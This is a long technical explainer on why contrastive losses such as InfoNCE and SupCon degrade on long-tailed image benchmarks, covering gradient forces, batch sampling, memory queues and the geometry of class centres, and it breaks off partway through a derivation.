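# Why contrastive learning degrades on long-tailed data, and how to diagnose and repair it

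## Background: contrastive losses, long-tailed data and what "degrades" means

Contrastive learning trains a neural network, called an encoder, to turn inputs, most often images, into vectors called embeddings. Samples that belong together should get embeddings close to each other, and all other samples should get embeddings far apart. Researchers developed the method mostly on datasets with roughly equal numbers of images per class, but real collections are rarely so balanced. In iNaturalist 2018, a collection of wildlife photographs, the species with the most training images has 1,000 and the one with the fewest has 2. Contrastive encoders trained on such data tend to recognise the rare classes poorly. Researchers usually suspect the loss itself, because most of the samples it pushes each embedding away from belong to common classes.

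### From an image to a point on a sphere

In *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) use an encoder that turns an image into a vector of 2,048 numbers. A small projection network maps that vector to one of 128 numbers, which is then rescaled to length one. Each image therefore becomes a point on the unit sphere, and the loss acts on these points. After training, they discard the projection network and keep the 2,048-number vector for later tasks.

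Because all vectors have length one, the inner product of two of them is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions. The fixed length also prevents the network from making the loss's softmax arbitrarily sharp by scaling up all its features, as Wang and Isola (2020) point out in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*.

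A training step starts from a batch of $N$ images. Two random augmentations of each (a crop, a flip, a change of colour) give $2N$ views. Take one view as the anchor, $i$. The other view of the same image, $j(i)$, is its positive, and the remaining $2N-2$ views are its negatives. Writing $z$ for a point on the sphere, the InfoNCE loss of that anchor is

$$\ell_i^{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_{j(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

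The numerator grows as the anchor and its positive move closer together. The denominator sums the same quantity over all $2N-1$ other views in the batch, including the positive. The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and behaves like the probability of picking the positive out of the batch. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) interpreted it this way when it introduced the name InfoNCE, although its positive was a later part of the same signal rather than a second crop. The loss falls when the positive moves closer to the anchor or the negatives move away from it.

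The temperature $\tau$ sets how much the nearest negatives dominate. Suppose one negative has similarity 0.9 with the anchor and another has 0.5. At $\tau = 1$, the nearer one weighs about 1.5 times as much in the denominator. At $\tau = 0.1$, which Khosla and colleagues use for all their results, it weighs about 55 times as much.

InfoNCE uses no labels, so a second photograph of the anchor's own species counts as a negative like any other (a class collision). The supervised contrastive loss, SupCon, uses the labels to fix this. Let $P(i)$ be the set of all other views in the batch that share the anchor's label. Then

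$$\ell_i^{\text{SupCon}} = -\sum_{p \in P(i)} \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\, \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \neq i} e^{z_i \cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

The loss takes a separate log-fraction for each positive and averages them. The denominator still runs over every other view, so it includes the positives as well as the negatives. On ImageNet, Khosla and colleagues reached 78.7% accuracy with the average outside the logarithm and 67.4% with it inside. If no other image in the batch shares the anchor's label, as is usually the case for a rare class in a random batch, $P(i)$ contains only the anchor's second view and SupCon reduces to InfoNCE for that anchor.

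### Alignment and uniformity

What does a low InfoNCE loss ask of the embeddings as a whole? Wang and Isola answer with two properties. Alignment means that positive pairs lie close together. Uniformity means that the embeddings spread evenly over the sphere. They measure each with a quantity that is better when lower:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{positive pairs}} \, \|f(x)-f(y)\|^{\alpha}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{random pairs}} \, e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2}$$

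Here $f$ is the encoder, including the rescaling to length one, and $\alpha$ and $t$ are positive constants. The uniformity measure uses an exponential because any set of embeddings with mean zero, including one that sits in two opposite clumps, would minimise a plain average of pairwise similarities.

Their main theorem ties both properties to the loss. As the number of negatives $M$ grows without limit,

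$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} - \log M \;\to\; -\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^-)\cdot f(x)/\tau}\Big]$$

Only perfect alignment minimises the first term, and perfect uniformity minimises the second if some encoder can achieve it. With a finite dataset, no encoder can achieve both, because perfect alignment maps all views of an image to a single point, and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere evenly. The theorem therefore describes two objectives that training trades off.

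The second term averages over samples, and classes do not appear in it. This makes little difference on balanced data. On long-tailed data, "spread evenly" means evenly per image, so the term does little to give a class with few images its own space.

### The regular simplex on balanced data

SupCon has labels, and for it a sharper result exists. Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, asked which arrangement of points makes the loss as small as possible. They let every embedding move freely, as if the encoder could realise any arrangement, and added up the loss over all possible batches of a given size. If every class has the same number of samples, the total is lowest if and only if two conditions hold:

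- all embeddings of one class collapse to a single point (class collapse);
- those points form a regular simplex, meaning that they sum to zero, have equal length and have the same inner product for every pair.

The zero sum determines the common inner product $d$. For $K$ points of length one, the squared length of the sum is $K + K(K-1)d$, which is zero when $d = -1/(K-1)$. Three classes are therefore 120 degrees apart, ten are about 96 degrees apart, and a thousand are barely more than 90 degrees apart, so with many classes the points are nearly perpendicular to each other. A simplex of $K$ points needs at least $K-1$ dimensions, so a 128-dimensional projection cannot hold one for 1,000 classes.

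No single arrangement minimises the loss of every batch. A batch with six samples of one class and one each of three others, for example, has its own optimal layout. In the theorem, the simplex minimises only the sum of the losses over all batches, and the proof relies on equal class counts. Jeong, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Representation Geometry in Supervised Contrastive Learning under Long-Tailed Data*, prove that with unequal counts the simplex is no longer the optimum of SupCon.

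Real networks trained on balanced data come close to the theoretical optimum. Graf and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and its SupCon loss ended at 824.731 against a theoretical minimum of 824.487. The angles between class means were still visibly smaller than predicted. Graf and colleagues attribute this to the last layer of a standard ResNet, which outputs no negative numbers, so two class means can never be more than 90 degrees apart. With 100 classes, the difference is too small to notice. This limit applies to angles measured at the encoder's output, before any projection, even when the data is balanced, so it is not a sign of imbalance.

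Cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss, has the same simplex optimum as SupCon on balanced data when embeddings have bounded length. The simplex therefore doesn't explain why the two losses give different results, and Graf and colleagues conjecture that the difference comes from how training reaches it.

### Long-tailed benchmarks

A dataset is long-tailed when a few head classes contain most of the samples and many tail classes contain few each. The imbalance factor measures this skew as the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. Most of the evidence comes from three image benchmarks.

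| Benchmark | Training images | Classes | Largest class | Smallest class | Imbalance factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT | about 11,000 | 100 | 500 | 5 | 100 |
| ImageNet-LT | 115.8K | 1,000 | 1,280 | 5 | 256 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 437.5K | 8,142 | 1,000 | 2 | 500 |

CIFAR-100-LT is made by removing training images from CIFAR-100, which has 500 per class. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019) introduced the method, which makes each class smaller than the one before by a constant ratio and leaves the test set unchanged. Versions with imbalance factors of 10 and 50 also exist. ImageNet-LT comes from *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (2019) and is a subset of ImageNet whose class sizes follow a Pareto distribution. iNaturalist 2018 is naturally long-tailed, and its 8,142 species are too many to form a simplex in the usual set-up.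 Jeong and colleagues use 1,024 dimensions for the contrastive loss, which is enough for ImageNet-LT but far too few for iNaturalist.

All three have balanced test sets. ImageNet-LT's has 50 images per class (*Long-Tailed Recognition by Mutual Information Maximization between Latent Features and Ground-Truth Labels*, 2023). A rare class therefore counts as much toward overall accuracy as a common one.

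Researchers also customarily score three groups of classes separately: many (more than 100 training images), medium (20 to 100) and few (fewer than 20). *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* introduced this split for ImageNet-LT, and recent work such as *LIFT+* (2025) still follows it. According to *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (2020), the many group in ImageNet-LT has 391 classes and 89,293 images, the medium group 473 classes and 24,910 images, and the few group 136 classes and 1,643 images.

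The few group makes up 13.6% of the classes, so a gain of 5 points there raises overall accuracy by only 0.7 points. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of performance on the tail. The group also makes up just 1.4% of the images. If an encoder spread the image embeddings evenly over the sphere, and classes did not overlap, those 136 classes would share 1.4% of its surface.

### Testing an encoder, and training it beside a classifier

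An encoder outputs vectors rather than class names, so measuring its accuracy takes a classifier on top. The common choice is a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder's embeddings. A linear probe may miss information that the embeddings contain. When van den Oord and colleagues probed speech features for the sounds being spoken, a linear classifier scored 64.6% and one with a single hidden layer scored 72.5%. On long-tailed data, a probe trained on skewed labels is itself biased towards head classes, so its errors on the tail combine that bias with any fault in the encoder. Training the probe on balanced labels avoids this bias.

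Much of the long-tail literature does not use a probe at all. It trains a classifier and a contrastive loss together, on top of one shared encoder. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, make three views of each image. One goes to the classification branch and two go to the contrastive branch, and the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LC}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}$$

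with $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 0.35$ on ImageNet-LT. The predictions come from the classification branch alone. The contrastive branch is there only to shape the shared encoder.

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LC}}$ is a cross-entropy loss with logit adjustment, a correction for class frequency. If $s_y$ is the classifier's raw score for the true class $y$ and $\pi_y$ is that class's share of the training data, then

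$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LC}} = -\log \frac{\exp(s_y + \log \pi_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(s_{y'} + \log \pi_{y'})}$$

Without some correction, a classifier trained on skewed data learns to favour the head classes. One correction adds the logarithm of each class's frequency to that class's score during training. On ImageNet-LT this gives the largest class an advantage of $\log 256 \approx 5.5$ over the smallest, so on an image of the smallest class, the classifier must learn to give the correct class a raw score at least that much higher than the largest class's. The added term is dropped at test time, but the classifier keeps the margin it learned.

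This arrangement works well in practice but makes contrastive losses hard to judge. In the ImageNet-LT comparison of Jeong and colleagues, overall accuracy was 55.2% with an InfoNCE branch and 55.8% with a SupCon branch, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.4. Both runs used the same logit-adjusted classifier, which accounts for much of the accuracy on tail classes. A small difference between the branches could therefore mean that the losses are about equally good, or that the classifier compensates for the worse one.

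### Three meanings of "degrades"

"Contrastive learning degrades on long-tailed data" can mean that it does worse on long-tailed data than on balanced data, worse on tail classes than on head classes, or worse than cross-entropy. Papers switch between these meanings, but evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

"Degrades" can mean that a model does worse when trained on long-tailed data than on balanced data. Testing this requires training the same network with the same loss on a skewed set and a balanced set of equal total size, then evaluating both on one balanced test set. The standard benchmarks mislead because their skewed training sets are smaller than the full balanced ones. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* reports that the error of a cross-entropy classifier on CIFAR-100 rises from 29.07% on the full data to 61.68% at an imbalance factor of 100,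 but the skewed set keeps only about 11,000 of the 50,000 training images. Some of that 33-point increase must come from having less data, and measuring how much would require a balanced control with about 110 images per class. Because these figures are for cross-entropy, they also show that this kind of drop in accuracy is not specific to contrastive losses.

De Alvis and Seneviratne (2024), in *A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements*, describe a measure for this comparison called relative accuracy. It divides a method's accuracy after long-tailed training by the accuracy of either plain cross-entropy or the method itself after balanced training, whichever is higher. On ImageNet-LT, they report a relative accuracy of 86.0% for a two-stage method whose accuracy is 49.3%. The ratio isolates the effect of imbalance only to the extent that the two training sets are otherwise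 alike.

"Degrades" can mean that a model does **worse on tail than on head classes**, which the many, medium and few scores measure directly. With a SupCon branch, Jeong and colleagues got 65.8% on the many group of ImageNet-LT and 36.1% on the few group. This gap alone shows very little about the loss, because tail classes have fewer images to learn from and every method does worse on them. The plain classifier in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*, a small network with no contrastive loss, scored 40.9% on the many group and 0.4% on the few group. To show that the negatives cause the gap, an experiment has to change the negatives while keeping the number of tail images fixed.

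One meaning of "degrades" is that SupCon's lead over cross-entropy shrinks or becomes a deficit as the imbalance grows. On balanced data the lead is small. Khosla and colleagues report 76.5% accuracy for SupCon against 75.3% for cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, and 78.7% against 78.2% on ImageNet. A fair test trains each loss alone on the same long-tailed data and then fits the same kind of classifier to both encoders. Two-branch results can't replace this test, because both models being compared are trained with cross-entropy. For example, Zhu and colleagues found that adding a SupCon branch to logit-adjusted cross-entropy raised accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT from 50.8% to 52.4%. This shows that even an uncorrected SupCon loss can help on long-tailed data, but not how SupCon would do alone.

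The choice of test can even reverse which encoder scores higher. Jeong and colleagues trained encoders on ImageNet-LT and tested them on 11 other image datasets. With a linear classifier on frozen features, a cross-entropy encoder averaged 64.2% and SimCLR, which uses InfoNCE, averaged 56.4%. When they fine-tuned the whole network on each new dataset, SimCLR averaged 79.6% and cross-entropy 76.3%. The long tail is not clearly the cause of SimCLR's deficit on frozen features, because SimCLR trains without labels and was already 8 points behind cross-entropy on balanced ImageNet in a comparison by Khosla and colleagues.

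## Working out how hard each class pushes on a rare-class sample

A training step moves each embedding in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The gradient gives that direction as a sum with one term for every other view in the batch, so adding up the terms for each class shows how hard that class pushes on a rare-class sample. These totals partly support the usual explanation that head classes dominate because they supply most of the negatives. They also show that a smaller class can push harder than a larger one if its samples are more similar to the rare-class sample, and that class size affects other parts of the loss.

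### The pull and the push on one anchor

Writing the logarithm of the fraction as a difference splits the SupCon loss of anchor $i$ into two parts:

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \frac{z_i \cdot z_p}{\tau} \;+\; \log \sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)$$

The derivative of the first part with respect to $z_i$ is $-1/\tau$ times the average of the positives. The derivative of the second part is $1/\tau$ times a weighted average of all the other views, in which view $a$ has the weight

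$$q_{ia} = \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}{\sum_{b \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_b/\tau)}$$

This weight is the view's softmax share of the denominator, and the shares of all the other views sum to 1. Let $N(i)$ be the set of negatives. Collecting terms gives the form that Khosla and colleagues derive:

$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left[\, -\sum_{p \in P(i)} \left(\frac{1}{|P(i)|} - q_{ip}\right) z_p \;+\; \sum_{n \in N(i)} q_{in}\, z_n \right]$$

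Training moves the anchor against the gradient, so it moves towards each positive $p$ with strength $1/|P(i)| - q_{ip}$ and away from each negative $n$ with strength $q_{in}$.

The pull strengths add up to 1 minus the positives' total share, which is the sum of the negatives' shares. The total pull on an anchor therefore equals the total push. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) points this out for InfoNCE, and the same algebra holds for SupCon. Class sizes can change how large this total is and how the classes divide it, but they can't make the push on an anchor exceed the pull.

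The embeddings stay on the sphere, so only the part of each term perpendicular to $z_i$ has any effect. For a view at cosine $s$, that part has length $\sqrt{1-s^2}$, which is 1 at $s=0$, 0.87 at $s=0.5$ and 0.44 at $s=0.9$. A positive already close to the anchor therefore contributes little.

The total push from class $c$ is the sum of its members' shares. If the batch holds $n_c$ views of the class, all at roughly cosine $s_c$ to the anchor, then

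$$Q_c = \sum_{n \in c} q_{in} \;\approx\; \frac{n_c \exp(s_c/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

The denominator is the same for every class, so a class's push is proportional to its count times the exponential of similarity over temperature. Using the class's average cosine for $s_c$ underestimates the push when its members vary, because most of the push comes from the few members that resemble the anchor. If half the members have cosine 0.5 and half have −0.5, the average cosine is 0, but at $\tau = 0.1$ the members' average weight is 74 times that of a view at cosine 0.

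### A batch of 100, 10 and 2

In a batch with 100 views of a head class, 10 of a medium class and 2 of a tail class, a tail-class anchor has one positive and 110 negatives. Early in training, before the encoder separates the classes, all similarities may be about equal. Each negative then pushes on the anchor about equally, so the head class supplies 100/110, or 91%, of the push. If the loss instead averages each class's negatives before adding the classes together, the head class supplies half.

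Zhu and colleagues also conclude that a negative class's gradient is proportional to its number of samples. They derive this by taking the cosine similarity to every hard negative to be about zero, so the conclusion holds when the similarities are equal, but not in general.

The example also overstates how much any single class contributes. The largest class in ImageNet-LT has 1,280 of 115,846 images, so it supplies about 1.1% of the negatives. Most of the push comes from the many group as a whole, whose 391 classes hold 77% of the images. They supply 77% of the push on a tail anchor if all negatives are equally similar to it, and would supply 39% if every class counted equally. Their pushes can also partly cancel because the 391 classes can lie in different directions, whereas the 100 head views in the small example all push the same way if their class is compact.

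### Count against nearness

At $\tau = 0.1$, one negative at cosine 0.5 has weight $e^5$, about 148, while a hundred negatives at cosine 0 have a total weight of 100. The correction for the sphere reduces 148 to about 129, so the near negative still outweighs the other hundred combined. At $\tau = 1$, its weight is only 1.65 against their 100, so the number of negatives matters more than how close they are.

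More generally, a class with $r$ times fewer negatives pushes equally hard if its cosine to the anchor is higher by $\tau \log r$.

| Ratio of counts | Extra cosine needed at τ = 0.07 | At τ = 0.1 | At τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 4.61 |
| 256 (ImageNet-LT) | 0.39 | 0.55 | 5.55 |
| 500 (iNaturalist 2018) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 6.21 |

Two cosines can differ by at most 2, so at $\tau = 1$ nearness can't make up for even a tenfold difference in count. Zhu and colleagues leave the temperature out of their analysis, and Jeong and colleagues set it to 1. But Zhu and colleagues train on the CIFAR benchmarks at 0.1, where count matters far less than in the setting they analyze.

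Wang and Liu showed that every negative pushes equally hard as the temperature grows without limit, and that only the nearest negative matters as it approaches zero. In practice, the model learned nothing useful when trained with the zero-temperature form of the loss, and the infinite-temperature form did clearly worse than the ordinary loss.

Head-class negatives can be both numerous and close to a tail-class sample, as when a rare bird looks like a common one, so nearness doesn't necessarily protect tail classes. Cao, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains*, argue that nearby majority-class negatives often surround minority samples. A head class also has more images, so it's more likely that a few of them resemble the anchor.

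The balance also changes during training. When all similarities are equal, the negatives make up 99% of the tail anchor's denominator. If its positive then reaches cosine 0.9 while the 110 negatives are at cosine 0, the negatives' share falls to 1.3% at $\tau = 0.1$ but only to 98% at $\tau = 1$. An encoder can often match two views of one photograph fairly easily, so at low temperature a tail anchor with no other positive may soon produce little gradient, whichever classes its negatives come from.

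### Three places where class size enters

Class size affects the loss through the number of positives an anchor has, the number of negatives each class supplies, and the number of anchors whose losses are summed over the batch. In the batch of 112 views, at equal similarity, these numbers work out as follows.

| Anchor's class | Positives | Negatives | Push on one anchor | Anchors | Push summed over the class's anchors |
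|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 99 | 12 | 0.11 | 100 | 10.8 |
| Medium | 9 | 102 | 0.92 | 10 | 9.2 |
| Tail | 1 | 110 | 0.99 | 2 | 2.0 |

One tail anchor receives nine times the push of one head anchor, and nine times the pull. Summed over each class, however, head anchors produce more than five times as much of both as tail anchors. Zhu and colleagues write that positives produce much larger gradients for head anchors than for tail anchors. In this batch, that is true of the class totals but not of individual anchors.

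When there are many classes, as Cao and colleagues note, positives are long-tailed but each class has a similar total number of negatives. Across ImageNet-LT, an image from the largest class has 114,566 negatives and one from the smallest has 115,841, a difference of about 1%. The number of other images with the same label ranges from 1,279 to 4. Head and tail anchors therefore have nearly the same negatives, most of which come from head classes.

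The number of anchors per class matters even when the loss averages negatives by class. Jeong and colleagues show this by grouping the summed loss by class. If a batch of $B$ samples has $B_y$ from class $y$, the average loss of that class's anchors has weight $B_y/B$ in the total. In the example, the weights are 89% for the head class and 1.8% for the tail class.

Those head anchors also act directly on tail samples, because every tail view is a negative for them. Ma, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Contrastive Loss for Long-Tailed Recognition*, derive the gradient for a view $k$ that is not the anchor. If $k$ is a negative of anchor $i$, then

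$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial z_k} = \frac{1}{\tau}\, q_{ik}\, z_i$$

Anchor $i$ therefore pushes $k$ away with strength $q_{ik}$, the same strength with which $k$ pushes $i$ away. At equal similarity, each of the 100 head anchors pushes a given tail view with strength 1/111, for a total of 0.90, and the 10 medium anchors add 0.09. The sum, 0.99, equals the push that the tail view receives as an anchor, so counting only its own loss misses half of the push on it.

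Averaging the negatives by class greatly increases the push that a tail view receives as a negative. Each of the three classes then makes up a third of a head anchor's denominator, and the two tail views split their third, so each view's share rises from 1/111 to 1/6. The combined push from the 100 head anchors on each tail view rises from 0.90 to 16.7. This is still 91% of the push the view receives as a negative, because 100 of the 110 anchors pushing on it are head anchors. Equalising the classes inside each anchor's loss therefore doesn't equalise the forces on a tail sample unless the anchors are also balanced.

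### How often a tail class is in the batch

So far the example has assumed that the tail class is present. On ImageNet-LT this is rare for the smallest classes. The probability that a random batch of 256 images contains at least one image of a 5-image class is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{5}{115{,}846}\right)^{256} \approx 0.011$$

The rare class appears in about 1.1% of batches, or 5 of the roughly 453 in an epoch. The largest class appears in 94% of batches and averages 2.8 images per batch.

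In the batches where each appears, the largest class has about 3 images and the smallest almost always has 1. The 256-fold imbalance is therefore the product of a roughly 3-fold difference in how many images a class has when it appears and a roughly 86-fold difference in how often it appears. Averaging by class within a batch can correct only the 3-fold difference.

An anchor from a rare class also usually has no positives from other images, because no other image of its class is in the batch. Two images of the same 5-image class share a batch about once in 20,000 batches. Zhu and colleagues train for 90 epochs on ImageNet-LT, so with random batches this would happen about twice in the whole run. SupCon therefore almost always reduces to InfoNCE for anchors from such a class.

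Tail classes rarely push each other directly, either. Over the same 90 epochs, two particular classes with 5 images each would appear together in about 5 batches, while each would appear with the largest class in about 420. This difference helps determine where the class centres settle.

Larger batches help only partly, because many classes still average less than one image per batch. *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that this is true of 212 classes in ImageNet-LT when the batch size is 4,096. With a memory of 8,192, 89 classes still average less than one image. With a batch of 256, so does every class with fewer than 453 training images.

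### What a memory queue changes

A memory queue stores embeddings from recent batches and uses them as extra positives and negatives. *Decoupled Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Xuan and Zhang, 2024) uses a queue of 65,536 embeddings with batches of 256. The queue is more than half the size of ImageNet-LT, so on average it holds 2.8 images of a 5-image class and 724 of the largest class. With this queue, the tail class is nearly always represented, and its anchors usually have positives from other photographs.

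The imbalance stays the same size, though. It used to show up mostly in how often a class was present, but now every denominator contains the full ratio of 256 to 1. With the queue, the smallest class still supplies anchors 5 times per epoch and the largest 1,280 times. The queue does remove one force, because the loss treats stored embeddings as constants, so head anchors can't push the tail embeddings in the queue.

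Stored embeddings come from earlier versions of the encoder, and Ma and colleagues warn that outdated ones can make training inconsistent. Using stored embeddings did little harm on balanced ImageNet, where Khosla and colleagues reached 79.1% accuracy with a memory of 8,192 embeddings and a batch of 256, compared with 78.7% with no memory and a batch of 6,144.

A queue also raises the total number of negatives, and the evidence on whether that helps on skewed data is mixed. In *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (2026), classifiers trained on long-tailed CIFAR data with supervised losses derived from InfoNCE usually became more accurate as the number of negatives grew, at imbalance factors of 50 and 100. In *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026), every performance measure got worse with more negatives on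 subsets of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 in which one class held about half the images. The losses and data differ, which may explain the disagreement. If all negatives are equally similar to the sample, adding more in the same class proportions doesn't change the head class's share of the push, so results about the total number are weak evidence about head negatives in particular.

### Second views and other photographs as positives

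Class size also affects what the positives teach. Xuan and Zhang separate an anchor's positives into its own augmented view and the other images of its class. Let $|P_i|$ be the number of other same-class images in the queue. SupCon gives all $|P_i| + 1$ positives the same target share, $1/(|P_i|+1)$. At the start of training every positive has a share close to zero, so each pulls about equally hard, and

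$$\frac{\text{pull from the augmented view}}{\text{pull from the other images}} \approx \frac{1}{|P_i|}$$

With the queue above, this ratio is about 0.14% for the largest ImageNet-LT class and about 35% for a 5-image class. The difference persists at convergence, where the augmented view's ideal share is about 0.14% for the largest class and 26% for the smallest.

Xuan and Zhang argue that this changes what the encoder learns. Matching different photographs of bees requires features that identify bees, whereas colour and texture may be enough to match two crops of one photograph. They measured the gradient ratio on ImageNet-LT and found it unbalanced across classes. In their retrieval examples, a SupCon encoder given a tail-class image returns images that look similar rather than images with the same content. These examples illustrate the problem but are too few to establish how common it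 is.

Their modified loss gives the augmented view a fixed target share of 10% in every class. Overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT rose from 51.2% to 52.6%, measured with a linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder with class-balanced sampling. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points on the many group, 1.4 on the medium group and 1.1 on the few group. If the unequal mix of positives mainly hurt tail classes, we would expect the few group to gain most. The change raises the augmented view's weight for the largest classes and lowers it for the smallest, and the accuracy figures don't show which adjustment helped.

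### When positives push each other away

The strength $1/|P(i)| - q_{ip}$ becomes negative when a positive's share exceeds $1/|P(i)|$, and the loss then pushes the anchor and that positive apart. For example, if an anchor has two positives at cosines 0.9 and 0.7, and the negatives' shares are negligible, the positives' shares at $\tau = 0.1$ are 0.88 and 0.12. The nearer positive's strength is then $1/2 - 0.88 = -0.38$.

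This happens because SupCon keeps every positive in the denominator. *Tuned Contrastive Learning* (2023) had already pointed out that this makes the loss treat positives partly as negatives and weakens the pull from distant ones. Ma and colleagues call the resulting forces conflicting gradients and argue that the loss should pull all positives together instead of pushing the easy ones away.

An anchor with a single positive can't have this conflict, because that positive's share can't exceed 1. This is the case for a tail class with one image in a two-view batch. Head classes have far more opportunities for conflict, since a class with $n$ images and $m$ views of each has $mn(mn-1)$ ordered positive pairs. Fifty head images give 9,900 pairs with two views and 39,800 with four, compared with 2 and 12 for one tail image. Ma and colleagues monitored training on ImageNet-LT and found that the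 proportion of conflicting gradients rose with class frequency.

Their modified loss keeps only one positive at a time in the denominator, adds class centres, and gives less weight to negatives from frequent classes. They compared it with SupCon on ImageNet-LT, pairing each loss with a logit-adjusted classifier trained on several views per image.

| Training | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
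| Classifier alone, four views | 70.6 | 58.3 | 39.5 | 60.4 |
| With SupCon, same number of views for all classes | 69.9 | 57.6 | 40.1 | 59.9 |
| With SupCon, more views for rarer classes | 70.1 | 58.3 | 40.6 | 60.4 |
| With the modified loss, more views for rarer classes | 70.7 | 59.1 | 40.6 | 61.1 |

Adding SupCon with equal views lowered accuracy on the many and medium groups but raised it on the few group. With the same allocation of views, the modified loss beat SupCon by 0.6 points on the many group and 0.8 on the medium group, and tied on the few group. This fits the idea that conflicts between positives mainly hurt common classes. The tie is no evidence that these conflicts, or the weighting of negatives that Ma and colleagues changed at the same time, were lowering accuracy on the rarest classes in this set-up.

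## Predicting where the class centres settle

We can predict where the classes end up by finding the arrangement of class centres that gives the lowest loss. The forces on one sample don't show this because they keep changing during training. On balanced data, the lowest-loss arrangement is the regular simplex. On long-tailed data, SupCon's lowest-loss arrangement puts the tail centres closer together, and they merge into one point (tail-centre collapse) if a single head class is extremely dominant. The size of the effect depends on the temperature and the number of head classes. At a temperature of 0.1, which is common in practice, the predicted distortion is much milder than the best-known theorem suggests.

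### Attraction and repulsion in one bound

Zhu and colleagues start from a lower bound on SupCon that they take from Graf and colleagues. Suppose an anchor has $|P|$ positives with mean cosine $\bar s_+$ to it and $|N|$ negatives with mean cosine $\bar s_-$. Then

$$\ell_i \;\ge\; \log\left(|P| + |N| \exp\frac{\bar s_- - \bar s_+}{\tau}\right)$$

The SupCon loss of an anchor is the logarithm of its denominator minus $\bar s_+/\tau$. Because the exponential function is convex, the average of several exponentials is at least the exponential of the average exponent. Applying this separately to the positive and negative terms in the denominator gives the bound. The bound is exact when similarity to the anchor is constant among the positives and constant among the negatives.

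The attraction term, $\bar s_+$, involves only the anchor's own class and is best when all embeddings of that class coincide, whatever the class sizes. The repulsion term, $\bar s_-$, averages over every negative in the batch, so each class contributes in proportion to its size. Zhu and colleagues conclude that imbalance mainly distorts the repulsion.

In the batch of 100 head, 10 medium and 2 tail views, a tail anchor has $\bar s_- = (100\,s_{\text{head}} + 10\,s_{\text{medium}})/110$. Lowering the cosine to the head class by 0.1 lowers this average by 0.091, while the same change for the medium class lowers it by only 0.009. Lowering the cosine to the head class therefore reduces the bound even if the cosine to the medium class rises by several times as much.

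One weak point in the argument is that class size changes the strength of the attraction, though not its target. Jeong and colleagues show that when a class has $B_y$ of the $B$ samples in a batch, the loss penalises its spread with a coefficient of $B_y^2/(B(B_y-1))$, which is roughly the class's share of the batch. Training therefore contracts head classes more strongly.

Averaging over all negatives also hides the near ones. If the tail anchor has cosine −0.9 to the 100 head views and 0.9 to the 10 medium views, $\bar s_-$ is −0.74, which looks like good separation even though the anchor is close to the medium class. Predicting the arrangement requires a bound that treats each class separately.

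### The theorem for one head class

If all embeddings of class $y$ sit at its centre $\bar z_y$, and one batch holds the whole dataset, the SupCon loss summed over all samples is

$$\sum_y N_y \log\Big(N_y - 1 + \sum_{k \neq y} N_k \exp\frac{\bar z_y \cdot \bar z_k - 1}{\tau}\Big)$$

where $N_y$ is the number of samples in class $y$. Any spread within a class raises the loss above this value, so the best arrangement is the set of centres that minimises it.

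In *Geometry of Long-Tailed Representation Learning*, Yi, Yao and colleagues (2025) solved this problem for one head class with $rn$ samples and $K-1$ tail classes with $n$ samples each. Their theorem requires $K \ge 3$, $n \ge 4$, an embedding with at least $K-1$ dimensions and a temperature of 1.

Two angles describe the arrangement: $\theta_1$ between the head centre and every tail centre, and $\theta_2$ between any two tail centres. Writing $x_1$ and $x_2$ for their cosines, the loss is at least

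$$f(x_1,x_2) = rn\log\big(rn-1+(K-1)n\,e^{x_1-1}\big) + (K-1)n\log\big(n-1+(K-2)n\,e^{x_2-1}+rn\,e^{x_1-1}\big)$$

The first part comes from the head anchors and the second from the tail anchors.

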